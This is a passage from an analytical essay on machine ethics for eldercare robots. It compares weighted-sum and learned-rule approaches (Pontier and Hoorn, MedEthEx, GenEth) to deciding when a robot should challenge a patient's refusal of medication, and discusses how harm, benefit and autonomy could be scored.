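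These differences would matter in a nursing home. Suppose a resident refuses a blood thinner because she wrongly believes she has already taken it. The drug protects her from a stroke but won't make her feel better, so a missed dose scores −1 on non-maleficence and 0 on beneficence. With the published weights, trying again scores 0.24 and accepting her refusal scores −0.24, so the robot tries again. With n = 0.2 and b = 0.9, which also match the ethicists' verdicts in every test case, accepting scores 0.3 and trying again scores −0.3, so the robot leaves her without the drug.

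One more case would narrow the range. In the previous section's example, a resident refuses a tablet because of a false belief, and the tablet would only spare her some mild harm. According to the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn cite, the carer should try again, but a weighted sum gives that verdict only if n is above 1. Adding this case would therefore rule out eleven twelfths of the permitted area, including the published weights, and non-maleficence would have to outweigh beneficence.

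Weights of 1, 1.1 and 0.6 pass this seventh test. Together with the bonus, they follow the consensus in all 18 combinations of scores that Anderson and colleagues allow for this kind of dilemma, while the published weights miss one. So a weighted sum with one extra rule can express the whole consensus, at least on this coarse scale. But autonomy no longer has the largest weight, and only the bonus keeps the robot from overriding a patient who is clear about what she wants.

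### A verdict that depends on the second decimal

With the published beneficence weight of 0.52, small changes in the numbers would change the verdict on the facial growth. Rounding the three weights to 1, 0.7 and 0.5 would give trying again and accepting the same total, 0, and the program could not choose between them. The verdict would flip if the autonomy weight were 5% higher, or if a doctor thought the surgery slightly less transformative and scored its benefit at 0.95 instead of 1.

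The non-maleficence weight, by contrast, could be anything from just above 0.48 to just below 1.23 without changing any of the six verdicts, as long as beneficence stays at 0.52. The cases therefore don't support the second decimal in 0.74. But whether the carer speaks again to a depressed man about an operation that could change his life depends on the second decimal in 0.52.

A designer could deal with this by having the program ask a person whenever the two actions score nearly the same. The margin between them is 0.04 in the facial growth case, compared with 1.52 for the frightened patient. But the margin also depends on the weights. With b = 0.9, the margin in the facial growth case would be 0.8, and the case would no longer look close.

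### Which ethicists?

Matching the verdicts also assumes that ethicists agree on when a decision is fully autonomous. Buchanan and Brock think the level of competence required rises with the risk of the decision, and an English court took the same view when it wrote, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against this idea and found that only 22 supported it.

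Another 12 held that the standard should stay the same, but that higher stakes call for stronger evidence that a patient meets it. All 12 appeared in 1990 or later, after Buchanan and Brock's book. The remaining seven accepted neither view. A common objection to a standard that rises with risk is that a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Another is that it allows paternalism, since a doctor who dislikes a refusal could call the risk high and the patient incompetent.

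On Buchanan and Brock's view, a mildly confused resident who refuses her heart drug would not get the bonus, though she would get it for refusing a vitamin with the same level of understanding. On the rival view, she keeps the bonus if she meets the ordinary standard, but the robot needs better evidence that she meets it before leaving her alone. A programmer could build either view as a check that runs before the sum. Changing the weights a, n and b would produce neither, because both views concern which refusals earn the top autonomy score.

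Fogal and Schwan (2023) think adjusting the standard is not enough and call for a more radical change in how doctors measure a patient's autonomy and what that measurement should decide. If they are right, dividing the refusals into two religious and four impaired ones may be wrong, and weights that reproduce all six verdicts would be fitted to a distinction that medical ethics should give up.

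## Can a machine learn the trade-off from example cases?

A machine can learn the trade-off for one narrow kind of dilemma. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues gave their medical adviser MedEthEx four cases of patients refusing treatment, with the right answers, and it learned a rule that covers all 18 combinations of scores they allowed. However, the four cases did not determine two of the 18 verdicts, which were guesses. A weighted sum with suitable weights and the bonus rule gives the same 18 verdicts. The rule that two of the researchers later developed for medication reminders no longer depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

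### From adding up pleasure to learning from cases

The team's first ethical program, Jeremy, did use a sum, following the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as a kind of arithmetic. For each person affected by an action, a user rated how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was, which the program scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total.

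Anderson and colleagues thought this was inadequate because it could permit killing one person to save five. They preferred Ross's prima facie duties, but worried that leaving conflicts between duties to judgment would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. So they collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program find a rule that fits them.

MedEthEx uses whole-number scores from −2 to 2. On non-maleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the carer could have prevented, and −1 means some harm. On beneficence, −2 means that the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly. On autonomy, accepting a patient's refusal scores 2 if the carer believes the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if not, while trying again always scores −1.

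The program then calculates a differential for each principle, which is one action's score minus the other's. If accepting scores 2 on autonomy and trying again scores −1, the differential in favour of accepting is 3. The program uses only the differentials, not how good or bad each action is in absolute terms.

### How the program finds a rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of weights. Each positive example is a pair of actions with the right one first, and each negative example is the same pair in reverse order. The program starts with a rule so general that it covers every example, then narrows it until it covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

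The first training case is the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic, where the right answer is to accept the refusal. The differentials for accepting are −4 for non-maleficence, −4 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy. The reversed pair, which is the wrong answer, has differentials of 4, 4 and −3.

The starting rule prefers the first action in a pair whenever every differential is at least −4, the lowest possible value, so it covers the wrong answer as well as the right one. Raising the minimum for non-maleficence or beneficence would not help, because the wrong answer scores higher on both. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −2 does help, because the wrong answer's autonomy differential is −3 and the right answer's is 3.

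In the second case, a patient refuses the virus medicine because of rumours. The right answer is again to accept the refusal, with differentials of 0, −2 and 2. The wrong answer has differentials of 0, 2 and −2, which the current rule would allow, so the program has to raise the autonomy minimum to −1. After two cases, it has in effect learned to accept every refusal.

This rule fails on the third case, the cancer patient in denial. The carer should try again, with differentials of 2, 2 and −2, but the rule rejects that answer and covers the wrong one. No single set of minimums fits all three cases, so the program has to use several sets, called clauses, and count an action as preferable if it satisfies any one of them. The fourth case, the facial growth, requires another clause.

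Anderson and colleagues report these four clauses:

| Clause | Non-maleficence differential | Beneficence differential | Autonomy differential | What it does in these dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 | Accepts every fully autonomous refusal |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | Accepts other refusals if there is no harm and no severe loss of benefit |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 | Tries again if there is any harm and the refusal is not fully autonomous |
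| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 | Tries again if there is a severe loss of benefit and the refusal is not fully autonomous |

In words, a carer should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. If A, N and B are the scores for accepting the refusal on autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, the rule is:

challenge if A = 1 and (N ≤ −1 or B = −2)

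### What the four cases did not settle

The four training cases leave 14 other combinations of scores. The right answers for twelve of these follow from common sense. For example, if a carer should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, the carer should also accept one when less is at stake.

In the other two combinations, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to some harm or severe harm, but to no loss of benefit. None of the four patients was in this position. The cancer patient stood to lose some benefit as well as suffer some harm, so his case supports trying again when both are present. The program's rule had to require some harm, because otherwise it would also have meant challenging the patient with the virus. The rule does not require a loss of benefit only because the program's method favours the most general rule that fits the cases.

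A more cautious program could have kept both requirements and still matched all four cases. The words "any harm" in the final rule therefore come partly from the learning method. The four cases don't settle what to do when the resident mistakenly refuses her blood thinner, since the drug only prevents harm.

Anderson and colleagues say they tested the rule on further cases, and they found it plausible because it fits Ross's view that harm matters more than a loss of benefit. Susan Anderson still stated it in the same form in a 2021 interview (*Towards Moral Machines*, by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues). Most ethicists may well say "any harm", but four cases are weak support for calling the rule a consensus, as Pontier and Hoorn do.

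### Does the rule do anything that weights cannot?

As long as the sum includes the bonus, Pontier and Hoorn's weights and the previous section's adjusted weights of 1, 1.1 and 0.6 both give the correct answer for every fully autonomous refusal in these 18 combinations.

The table shows the nine combinations in which the refusal is not fully autonomous. Each margin is the total for trying again minus the total for accepting the refusal, so a robot using the weighted sum tries again when the margin is positive.

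| Harm | Loss of benefit | Learned rule | Margin with weights 1, 0.74, 0.52 | Margin with weights 1, 1.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| None | Some | Accept | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| None | Severe | Try again | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some | None | Try again | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Some | Some | Try again | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Some | Severe | Try again | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Severe | None | Try again | 0.48 | 1.20 |
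| Severe | Some | Try again | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Severe | Severe | Try again | 1.52 | 2.40 |

Pontier and Hoorn's weights differ from the rule only in the fourth row, one of the two combinations that the training cases left open. The rule and the weights both fit all four training cases. Asking ethicists about a patient who faces mild harm and nothing else would settle the disagreement.

The adjusted weights match the rule in every row, but the scores are close for one of the fully autonomous refusals. When both severe harm and a severe loss of benefit are at stake, accepting the refusal scores 1.3 and overriding it scores 1.2. With a bonus of 1.8 instead of 2, overriding it would score higher.

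A designer could also learn weights from cases, since each verdict is a condition that the weights must satisfy. But people can read the learned rule more easily. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue in *GenEth* that a choice can be explained by citing the clause that decided it and the case behind that clause. If a relative hears that the robot fetched a nurse because a dose was missed and harm was likely, they can dispute those reasons more easily than a margin of 0.10. Anderson and Anderson also say that the method suits ethics because agreed cases are scarce.

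### Where the learned rule contradicts itself

A weighted sum gives each action a single total, so it can always rank them. The learned rule only compares actions in pairs, and outside the 18 combinations it can rank each of two actions above the other.

Suppose a strong painkiller would make a resident much more comfortable but also somewhat likely to fall, and she has no preference. Giving it scores −1 on non-maleficence and 2 on beneficence, and withholding it scores 1 and −2. Withholding it is preferable under clause 3 because that prevents some harm, but giving it is preferable under clause 4 because of the large benefit. The training cases could not have revealed this contradiction, because in none of them is one action better on non-maleficence and the other better on beneficence.

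Anderson and colleagues count 729 possible combinations of differentials for the three principles. In 151 of them, about a fifth, each action is preferable to the other under the rule. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson suggested that a machine could choose either action if the duties are closely tied and time has run out. But the painkiller is not obviously a close case, and with either set of weights in the table above, giving it to her has the higher sum.

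Adding a third action can also make the rule go round in a circle. Suppose the carer of the religious patient could drop the subject for now and have a nurse raise it tomorrow, which scores 0 on both health principles and 1 on autonomy. Under the rule:

- Accepting the refusal is preferable to trying again.
- Trying again is preferable to waiting until tomorrow.
- Waiting until tomorrow is preferable to accepting the refusal.

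No action comes out best, which matters for a robot because it usually has more than two options. Anderson and colleagues expected to refine the rule whenever a new case conflicted with it. More training cases could remove the contradictions, but a designer would first have to notice them.

### The rule for medication reminders

Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, a program that helps ethicists develop such rules for any field. MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and scores, whereas GenEth builds both as an ethicist enters cases. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist has given them opposite answers, the program prompts the ethicist to change one of the answers, add a morally relevant feature or use a wider range of scores.

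An earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* (2013), shows how this works for a patient who refuses medicine after a reminder. The machine can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or not. In the first case, missing the dose will harm the patient, so the machine should notify. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the machine should not notify. The GenEth program then prompts the ethicist for a reason not to notify, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

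In the third case, the medicine would clear up debilitating symptoms, and the right answer is to notify. This case at first has the same scores as the second, so the ethicist widens the scale for benefit from one step in each direction to two. GenEth then produces the rule that the machine should notify if missing the dose would cause harm or a large loss of benefit.

The Andersons report that this rule gives equivalent answers to the one MedEthEx learned, but that is true only of refusals that are not fully autonomous. In a footnote, they explain that the new dilemma does not need as wide a range of scores for autonomy, so the rule does not separate fully autonomous refusals from others. If the resident understands what her heart drug does and refuses it because it made her ill, the machine still notifies the nurse under the new rule, whereas in MedEthEx the carer would have to accept the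 refusal.

There is a reasonable case for the simpler rule. The robot can tell a nurse without pressing the patient again, and a nurse can judge better than a robot whether the patient understands her decision. But the rule means the patient cannot keep her refusal private, however clearly she has thought it through.

The simpler rule gives fully autonomous refusals no special status, so it also removes the Andersons' original reason for avoiding weights. Weights of 1 for autonomy, 1.1 for preventing harm and 0.6 for benefit give the right answer for every combination of harm and benefit on GenEth's scale, without any bonus.

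In a fourth case, a patient does not respond to the reminder. The medicine would bring only a small benefit, as in the second case, but the ethicist wants the machine to notify. GenEth detects the conflict, and the ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction. In the nursing home, this would let the robot distinguish between a resident who refuses her vitamin and one who doesn't respond, perhaps because she is unwell.

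### EthEl and the Nao robot

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot, EthEl, that works in an assisted living facility. EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is talking to someone and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without it. He ignores the robot. It explains the problem, and when he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse.

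EthEl is a story about the near future, but the Andersons also put a learned rule into a prototype based on Nao, a small humanoid robot, which they believed was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes running the approach on both a simulated robot and a real one. These demonstrations show that a learned rule can control a machine, but they are not evidence that old people do better in its care.

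Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how the system decides. It has six possible actions:

- charge its battery
- remind the patient to take a medicine
- engage a patient who has not moved for some time
- warn the patient that it will notify an overseer
- notify the overseer
- look for tasks

The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, a series of branching questions, uses these facts to score each action on seven duties. The tree was built from examples the project's ethicist provided. The learned rule then ranks the six actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

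Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores for one situation. Reminding the patient scores 1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. On autonomy, reminding scores 0, warning −1 and notifying −2. Reminding therefore does not count against autonomy here, whereas in MedEthEx trying again always does.

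The ten facts don't include which medicine the patient has refused or why, so the robot can't tell a vitamin from a heart drug, or a considered refusal from a confused one. When she refuses, it can warn her and then notify someone if she ignores the warning. The Finnish dispenser does much the same, but without the warning. The cases used to develop the reminder rule distinguish small benefits from serious harm, so the robot's inputs are less detailed than the ethical distinctions it was supposed to apply.

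According to Liao and colleagues, the version of the robot that existed in 2018 also could not explain its actions, because much of its knowledge was implicit in the decision tree, the scores and the training cases. They proposed a formal system of arguments that would let it justify a choice. The main advantage of a readable rule is that it helps explain what the robot does, but a full explanation also has to cover where the scores came from.

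### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine is intelligent by comparing its answers with a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to ethics. In their Ethical Turing Test, a machine passes if a significant number of its answers to ethical dilemmas match those of an ethicist.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take control from the driver. GenEth had developed a separate rule for each topic. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the system's.

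This overstates how well the rules generalise. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, for which the system already had the answers. One of the five ethicists also belonged to the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

Some of the majorities also depended on the project's own ethicist. Anderson and Anderson report that all five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 questions and that a majority did on the other 11. They take this as evidence of a consensus. Those 11 questions drew 17 disagreements, with no more than two on any one, so six must have had two each. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's ethicist supplied the majority.

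The outside ethicists still agreed with the system in a large majority of cases, a respectable result for rules learned from so few cases. But the most disputed of the four areas was whether to challenge a patient's refusal. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to use a machine in such a sensitive area. They also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. By that standard, a care robot should probably leave the harder refusals to people, including some of the kind MedEthEx was built for.

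The Andersons thought that rewording the questions to make their ethical features clearer would improve the score. It might, but it would also make the test easier than real care, where no one points out the relevant features. An ethicist who notices something the scores omit may also be right to disagree. The philosophers John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim object more fundamentally that agreement with ethicists' intuitions is the wrong foundation for machine ethics.

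### What became of the method

No one appears to have independently repeated the Ethical Turing Test, and no care service seems to have adopted MedEthEx or GenEth. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, cite the test as one of the few formal evaluations in machine ethics. They say most other projects have had either no evaluation or an informal one.

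Dyoub and Lisi's own system, which they illustrate with a medical dilemma, first estimates the ethical risk of a situation and then chooses an action. It uses fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. Experts write these rules by hand in the current version, though the system could in principle learn them from data. The researchers then convert the rules into a diagram that a program can check for gaps and contradictions. This check could help with a rule like MedEthEx's, which works on every case its designers considered but contradicts itself elsewhere.

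Inductive logic programming is still in use. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies it to legal decisions, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses it to turn a trained agent's behaviour into rules that people can inspect. These rules describe what the agent already does; they don't control it. A designer could use the same approach to check whether a care robot that runs on a language model treats a confused refusal differently from a considered one.

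*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes newer programs that can also learn rules with exceptions from small sets of examples. Such rules suit the case of the refused pill well, because the MedEthEx rule amounts to "try again if there is harm or a severe loss of benefit, unless the refusal is fully autonomous". *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a model that can produce rules for a new field without retraining. Its rules have the same structure as the Andersons', a set of alternative clauses that each list several conditions. The model still needs examples labelled with the right answers, and someone would have to ask the ethicists for the answer in cases of mild harm, where the MedEthEx rule and Pontier and Hoorn's weights differ.

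## How would a robot measure harm, benefit and autonomy?

All the systems described so far score harm, benefit and autonomy from human judgements rather than measuring them directly. Someone makes these judgements before or during the case, or when building the robot. Anderson and Anderson list three ways for a robot to get its values: a user can supply them, the robot can calculate them from data entered earlier, or it can sense them. Autonomy is the hardest to score by any of these methods.

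The earlier example of the blood thinner, which only protects against a stroke, shows how they differ. At 8 a.m., the resident refuses it because she wrongly believes she has already taken it.

### A nurse answers set questions

Anderson and colleagues gave MedEthEx a series of branching questions for each principle, and it bases its scores on the user's answers. Each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a score. In this case, the questions might cover how badly a missed dose could harm the resident and whether she understands what she is refusing. A nurse finds this morning's tablet in the pill box and answers that the refusal is based on a mistake, so accepting the refusal scores 1 on autonomy instead of 2. The nurse considers a stroke a severe harm, so accepting the refusal also scores −2 on non-maleficence, and the program recommends trying again.

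So far, a nurse has supplied most of these measurements by answering the system's questions. Anderson and colleagues chose to start with an adviser system partly because getting the necessary data is a problem for AI in general, and an adviser can prompt a person for it. But the method is of little use to an unsupervised robot, which has no nurse to ask, and a nurse who is present could usually just talk to the resident.

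### A doctor enters values in advance

An early software version of EthEl, the reminder robot, required an overseer, most likely a doctor, to enter five values for each medicine: the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the hours until that harm would occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and the hours until that benefit would be lost. The program used these values to raise the scores for reminding the patient or notifying someone as time passed.

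Suppose the harm score for the blood thinner rises steadily from 0 to its maximum of 1 over 24 hours, and the robot uses Pontier and Hoorn's weights. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the robot tries again once 2 × 0.74 × harm exceeds 1, which requires a harm score above 0.68. That would happen shortly after midnight. If the doctor had entered 12 hours instead of 24 and nothing else changed, it would happen shortly after four in the afternoon.

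If the rising score tracks harm that has already happened, the robot waits until two thirds of the damage is done. The doctor would need to enter how long the harm remains preventable, rather than how long it takes to occur.

These entries describe only the medicine. A doctor can't know in advance why a resident will refuse it, so the same entries apply whether the resident is mistaken or has thought the decision over.

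### The robot uses its own sensors and models

In *A Value Driven Agent*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) show how perceptions such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning" are used to produce a table of scores for each action. Their Nao robot used movement detection, spoken replies, camera images and information entered by an overseer. It would register that a resident had refused medication, but not why she refused it.

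A newer robot could ask her why she is refusing and, if she says she took the tablet at seven, check the dispenser's record, although that would show only that a tablet left the machine, not that she swallowed it. A false belief about a tablet is probably one of the easiest impairments for a machine to detect, because the machine can check the belief against a record. There is no such record of pressure from her daughter, or of a fear that began when a friend died.

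Pain and distress are harder to detect when the patient can't report them. In Anderson and Anderson's story about the robot EthEl, a resident in distress asks it to alert a nurse, so the robot doesn't have to detect the distress itself. Many people with advanced dementia can't ask for help this way. PainChek, an app for assessing their pain, analyses the face automatically but relies on a carer to answer questions about voice, movement and behaviour. Even an accurate pain reading would not be enough to score harm, because it would not show whether a missed dose of medicine caused the pain or whether taking it now would help.

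Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Such robots would have to gauge intentions, sarcasm and the probability of harm. A resident who says "lovely, more poison" when offered a pill may be refusing it or joking. The trials of the Pepper prototype counted completed tasks, so they do not show that a robot can recognise a considered refusal.

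### A formula for autonomy

The two-part measure of autonomy that Pontier and colleagues built into Moral Coppélia has six inputs, each between 0 and 1:

- positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- negative autonomy = a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity
- autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Suppose a resident scores 0.8 on each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection. Multiplying the scores gives a positive autonomy of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 0.51, which is much lower than any of the three. If nobody interferes with her, her negative autonomy is 1 and her overall autonomy is also about 0.51.

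Pontier and colleagues multiply the three inputs because each ability is useless without the others. If a patient has no information about the consequences, it doesn't matter how well he could have reasoned about them. This is a good reason for the result to be 0 when any input is 0. But taking the lowest input would also give 0 in that case, and would give the resident 0.8.

Multiplication also makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the abilities. If "information" were split into knowledge of the illness and knowledge of the drug, and she scored 0.8 on each, her autonomy score would fall to 0.41 although nothing about her had changed. The inputs also overlap, so one impairment can lower the result three times. Poor memory, for example, can reduce what she knows, how well she thinks and how far she can reflect.

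In the formula, a second reminder can raise or lower autonomy depending on what it tells the resident, which Pontier and Hoorn's fixed score of −0.5 for trying again does not capture. If the resident's information is 0.5, her autonomy is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. A second reminder lowers her mental integrity to 0.7, which, with equal weights, reduces negative autonomy to 0.9. Her autonomy still rises to 0.46 if the reminder explains what the pill is for and raises her information to 0.8, but it falls to 0.29 if the reminder only repeats the request. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, which describes the same two-part approach, suggests using it where a robot has to limit a person's freedom from interference to improve their ability to choose.

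The weighted sum for negative autonomy is less convincing. Pontier and colleagues add these inputs together so that a loss of privacy alone doesn't remove most of a person's self-determination. With equal weights, however, a clear-headed patient who is injected by force but keeps her privacy and mental integrity has an autonomy of 0.67, higher than the 0.51 of the slightly forgetful resident whom nobody interferes with.

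Because this formula multiplies its inputs, it gives the maximum autonomy score of 1 only if every input is 1, and the bonus rule applies only to that score. Pontier and Hoorn themselves question whether any patient can be fully autonomous, so a robot that applied both the formula and the rule literally would protect almost nobody's refusal.

The inputs omit some of what philosophers mean by autonomy, such as the authentic choices and valuable ends discussed in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*. A woman who has deferred to her husband for fifty years may be well informed, clear-headed and able to explain her reasons, but one could still ask whether her refusal is really her own.

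The larger practical problem is that Pontier and colleagues have the system "make an estimation" of how each input will change but don't explain how it would do so. The system's agreement with Dutch judges doesn't show that a robot could make these estimates, because a court has evidence about the patient's condition before it decides, while a robot whose patient refuses a pill may have only one sentence and a camera image.

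### How clinicians assess capacity

Clinicians who assess decision-making capacity look at similar abilities but combine them differently. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. Failing any one of these is enough, much as a single 0 makes the formula's result 0. But the Act does not multiply partial weaknesses, so a resident who does all four well enough has capacity even if she does none perfectly.

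The assessor starts by presuming that she has capacity and must take practicable steps to help her decide. For the missed blood thinner, that could mean showing her the tablet still in the box. She may then take it. If she still refuses, her reason may differ from the one she first gave. A robot that scores her autonomy from her first "no" is scoring a decision that might change with a minute's help.

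The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview, comes closer to a score. It rates understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice separately, but has no total or pass mark, so the clinician still has to judge whether the patient is competent. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. Pontier and Hoorn's cancer patient might be able to repeat everything his doctor said about chemotherapy and still score low on appreciation, because he is convinced that he doesn't have cancer. Moral Coppélia has no separate input for appreciation, so a designer would have to include it under reflection, and could easily give the patient a high score for information because he can repeat what he was told.

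### Probability and severity in one number

Even a careful nurse would struggle to score the missed blood thinner on MedEthEx's scale, where −2 stands for harm that is both severe and likely. A stroke is severe, but one missed dose is unlikely to cause one. The nurse who entered −2 was thinking of the severity. Another nurse could enter 0 because of the low probability, and MedEthEx would then recommend accepting the refusal.

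Jeremy, the team's earlier program, rated severity and likelihood separately. A very bad but unlikely outcome scored −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, and a somewhat bad but very likely one scored −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. This is better, but the lowest probability available was 0.2, so a one-in-a-thousand risk counted the same as a one-in-five risk.

Small risks also add up. If each missed dose carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a stroke, thirty missed doses would carry a risk of about 3%. A program that scored each morning's refusal separately and rounded its risk down to 0 would accept all thirty.

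### One event counted as both harm and lost benefit

Pontier and Hoorn give non-maleficence and beneficence identical scores in four of their six cases. In the chemotherapy case, the scores match because the harm of refusing, which they describe as "dying sooner", and the lost benefit, "the chance of a longer life", are the same few months.

With the published weights, the program matches the ethicists' verdict on the cancer patient only because it counts the lost months under two principles. If it counted them under either one alone, it would accept the patient's refusal.

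The two entries are legitimate when they describe different effects. A heart drug might prevent a stroke and also relieve breathlessness, and a patient could have either effect without the other. A designer could check whether the effects are separable in this way before filling in both columns.

Pain raises a similar problem with autonomy, because it is both a harm and one of the inner constraints that can make a decision less than fully autonomous. If a resident in pain refuses her painkiller, the pain strengthens the case for trying again under non-maleficence and weakens the case for accepting her refusal under autonomy. This may be justified if the pain is clouding her judgement, but a robot that lowers her autonomy score whenever it detects pain is counting the pain twice.

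### Scales with uneven steps

The harm and benefit scales also assume equal steps, the same unproven assumption that caused problems at the top of the autonomy scale. Suppose severe outcomes, which score 1, were ten times as bad as milder ones, so that the middle step should be 0.1 instead of 0.5. For the cancer patient, trying again would then score 0.75 lower than the alternative instead of 0.26 higher, although the weights and the order of the steps are the same.

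Scales can also differ between principles. In GenEth's scheme for medication reminders, the duty to minimise harm runs from −1 to 1 and the duty to maximise benefit from −2 to 2. This difference is not a problem for the learned rule, which sets a separate minimum for each duty. But if a designer put those scores into Pontier and Hoorn's formula, a large loss of comfort would score −1.04, which is worse than the −0.74 for the greatest possible harm, including death.

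How much a second attempt intrudes on a patient may not be constant either. Pontier and Hoorn set it at −0.5 in all six cases, but they also mention TUG, a hospital robot that workers on a post-natal ward loved and workers on a cancer ward found so annoying that they kicked it. Patients presumably vary too, and the same patient may welcome a reminder one day and resent it the next.

### When a wrong score reverses the decision

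Even if the weights are exactly right and the designer has avoided all these faults, a wrong score can still lead to the wrong action. With a harm score of 1 for the missed blood thinner, the robot tries again. If the doctor enters 0.6 instead, accepting the resident's refusal scores 0.06 and trying again scores −0.06, so the robot leaves the resident without the drug.

Autonomy is the hardest score to measure, and errors in it can have the largest effect because of the bonus. Changing the harm scores from severe to none moves the gap between the two actions by 1.48, and doing the same with benefit moves it by 1.04. If the robot mistakes an irrational fear for a settled conviction, the score for accepting rises by 2.5, with 0.5 coming from the autonomy score and 2 from the bonus.

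A fairly accurate robot could still make many such mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 100 refusals in a dementia unit are confused and 20 are considered, and the robot classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will treat 18 considered refusals and 8 confused ones as fully autonomous, so nearly a third of that group will come from people who don't understand what they are refusing.

A designer might try to address this by having the robot use probabilities. Suppose a patient refuses the life-saving antibiotic, and the robot assigns a 70% probability to his decision being fully autonomous. If it averages the two possible autonomy scores, 1 and 0.5, weighted by their probabilities, it gets 0.85. This is below the maximum, so no bonus applies and the robot tries again. If it instead calculates the total for each possibility and then averages the totals, accepting the refusal scores (0.7 × 1.74) + (0.3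 × −0.76) = 0.99. This is higher than the 0.76 for trying again, so the robot accepts.

Averaging the totals seems more sensible because it accounts for the possibility that the patient has a right to refuse. It also makes the robot require more certainty when more is at stake, which some ethicists who reject a rising standard of competence recommend. To accept a refusal, the robot must be more than 61% sure that the refusal is fully autonomous if the patient will probably die, but only about 10% sure for the milder complications.

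The 61% comes from the size of the bonus, which Pontier and Hoorn did not choose with uncertainty in mind. A bonus of 1.1 would reproduce the same six verdicts, but the robot would then have to be 95% sure before it accepted a refusal that would probably kill the patient.

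## Where should the weights come from, and whose should they be?

Pontier and Hoorn chose their weights themselves, and six cases are too few to show whether they chose well. A designer could instead ask people how much each principle matters, fit the weights to cases that ethicists have already decided, or let the person in care set them. People's answers about principles in general are a poor guide to their judgments about particular patients. Fitting weights to cases works moderately well, but the weights then reproduce the judgments of whoever decided those cases. Letting the person in care set the weights has the strongest moral argument, but Misselhorn, who proposes it, excludes people with cognitive impairments, and many people who refuse pills have such impairments.

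### Turning comparisons into weights

Few people could say offhand whether autonomy deserves a weight of 0.16 or 0.27. With the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed for complex decisions, they answer easier questions. A person compares two principles at a time and says which matters more and how strongly, from 1 (equally) to 9.

Suppose someone says that non-maleficence is twice as important as autonomy and twice as important as beneficence, and that autonomy and beneficence are equally important. Weights of 0.5 for non-maleficence and 0.25 for each of the others match all three answers exactly. With more principles, the answers usually conflict, so the weights can only approximate them.

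It puts the answers in a table with a row and a column for each principle. If someone rates autonomy 5 against beneficence, the cell for beneficence against autonomy gets 1/5. The calculation can start with equal weights. It multiplies each number in a row by the weight of that column's principle, adds up the row, and rescales the row totals so that they sum to 1. These totals are the new weights, and the calculation repeats until they stop changing. (The result is the table's principal eigenvector.)

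The method also measures how badly the answers conflict. Its consistency ratio is 0 for perfectly consistent answers and 1 for answers as inconsistent as random ones. Saaty recommends a limit of 0.10.

### What 94 students answered

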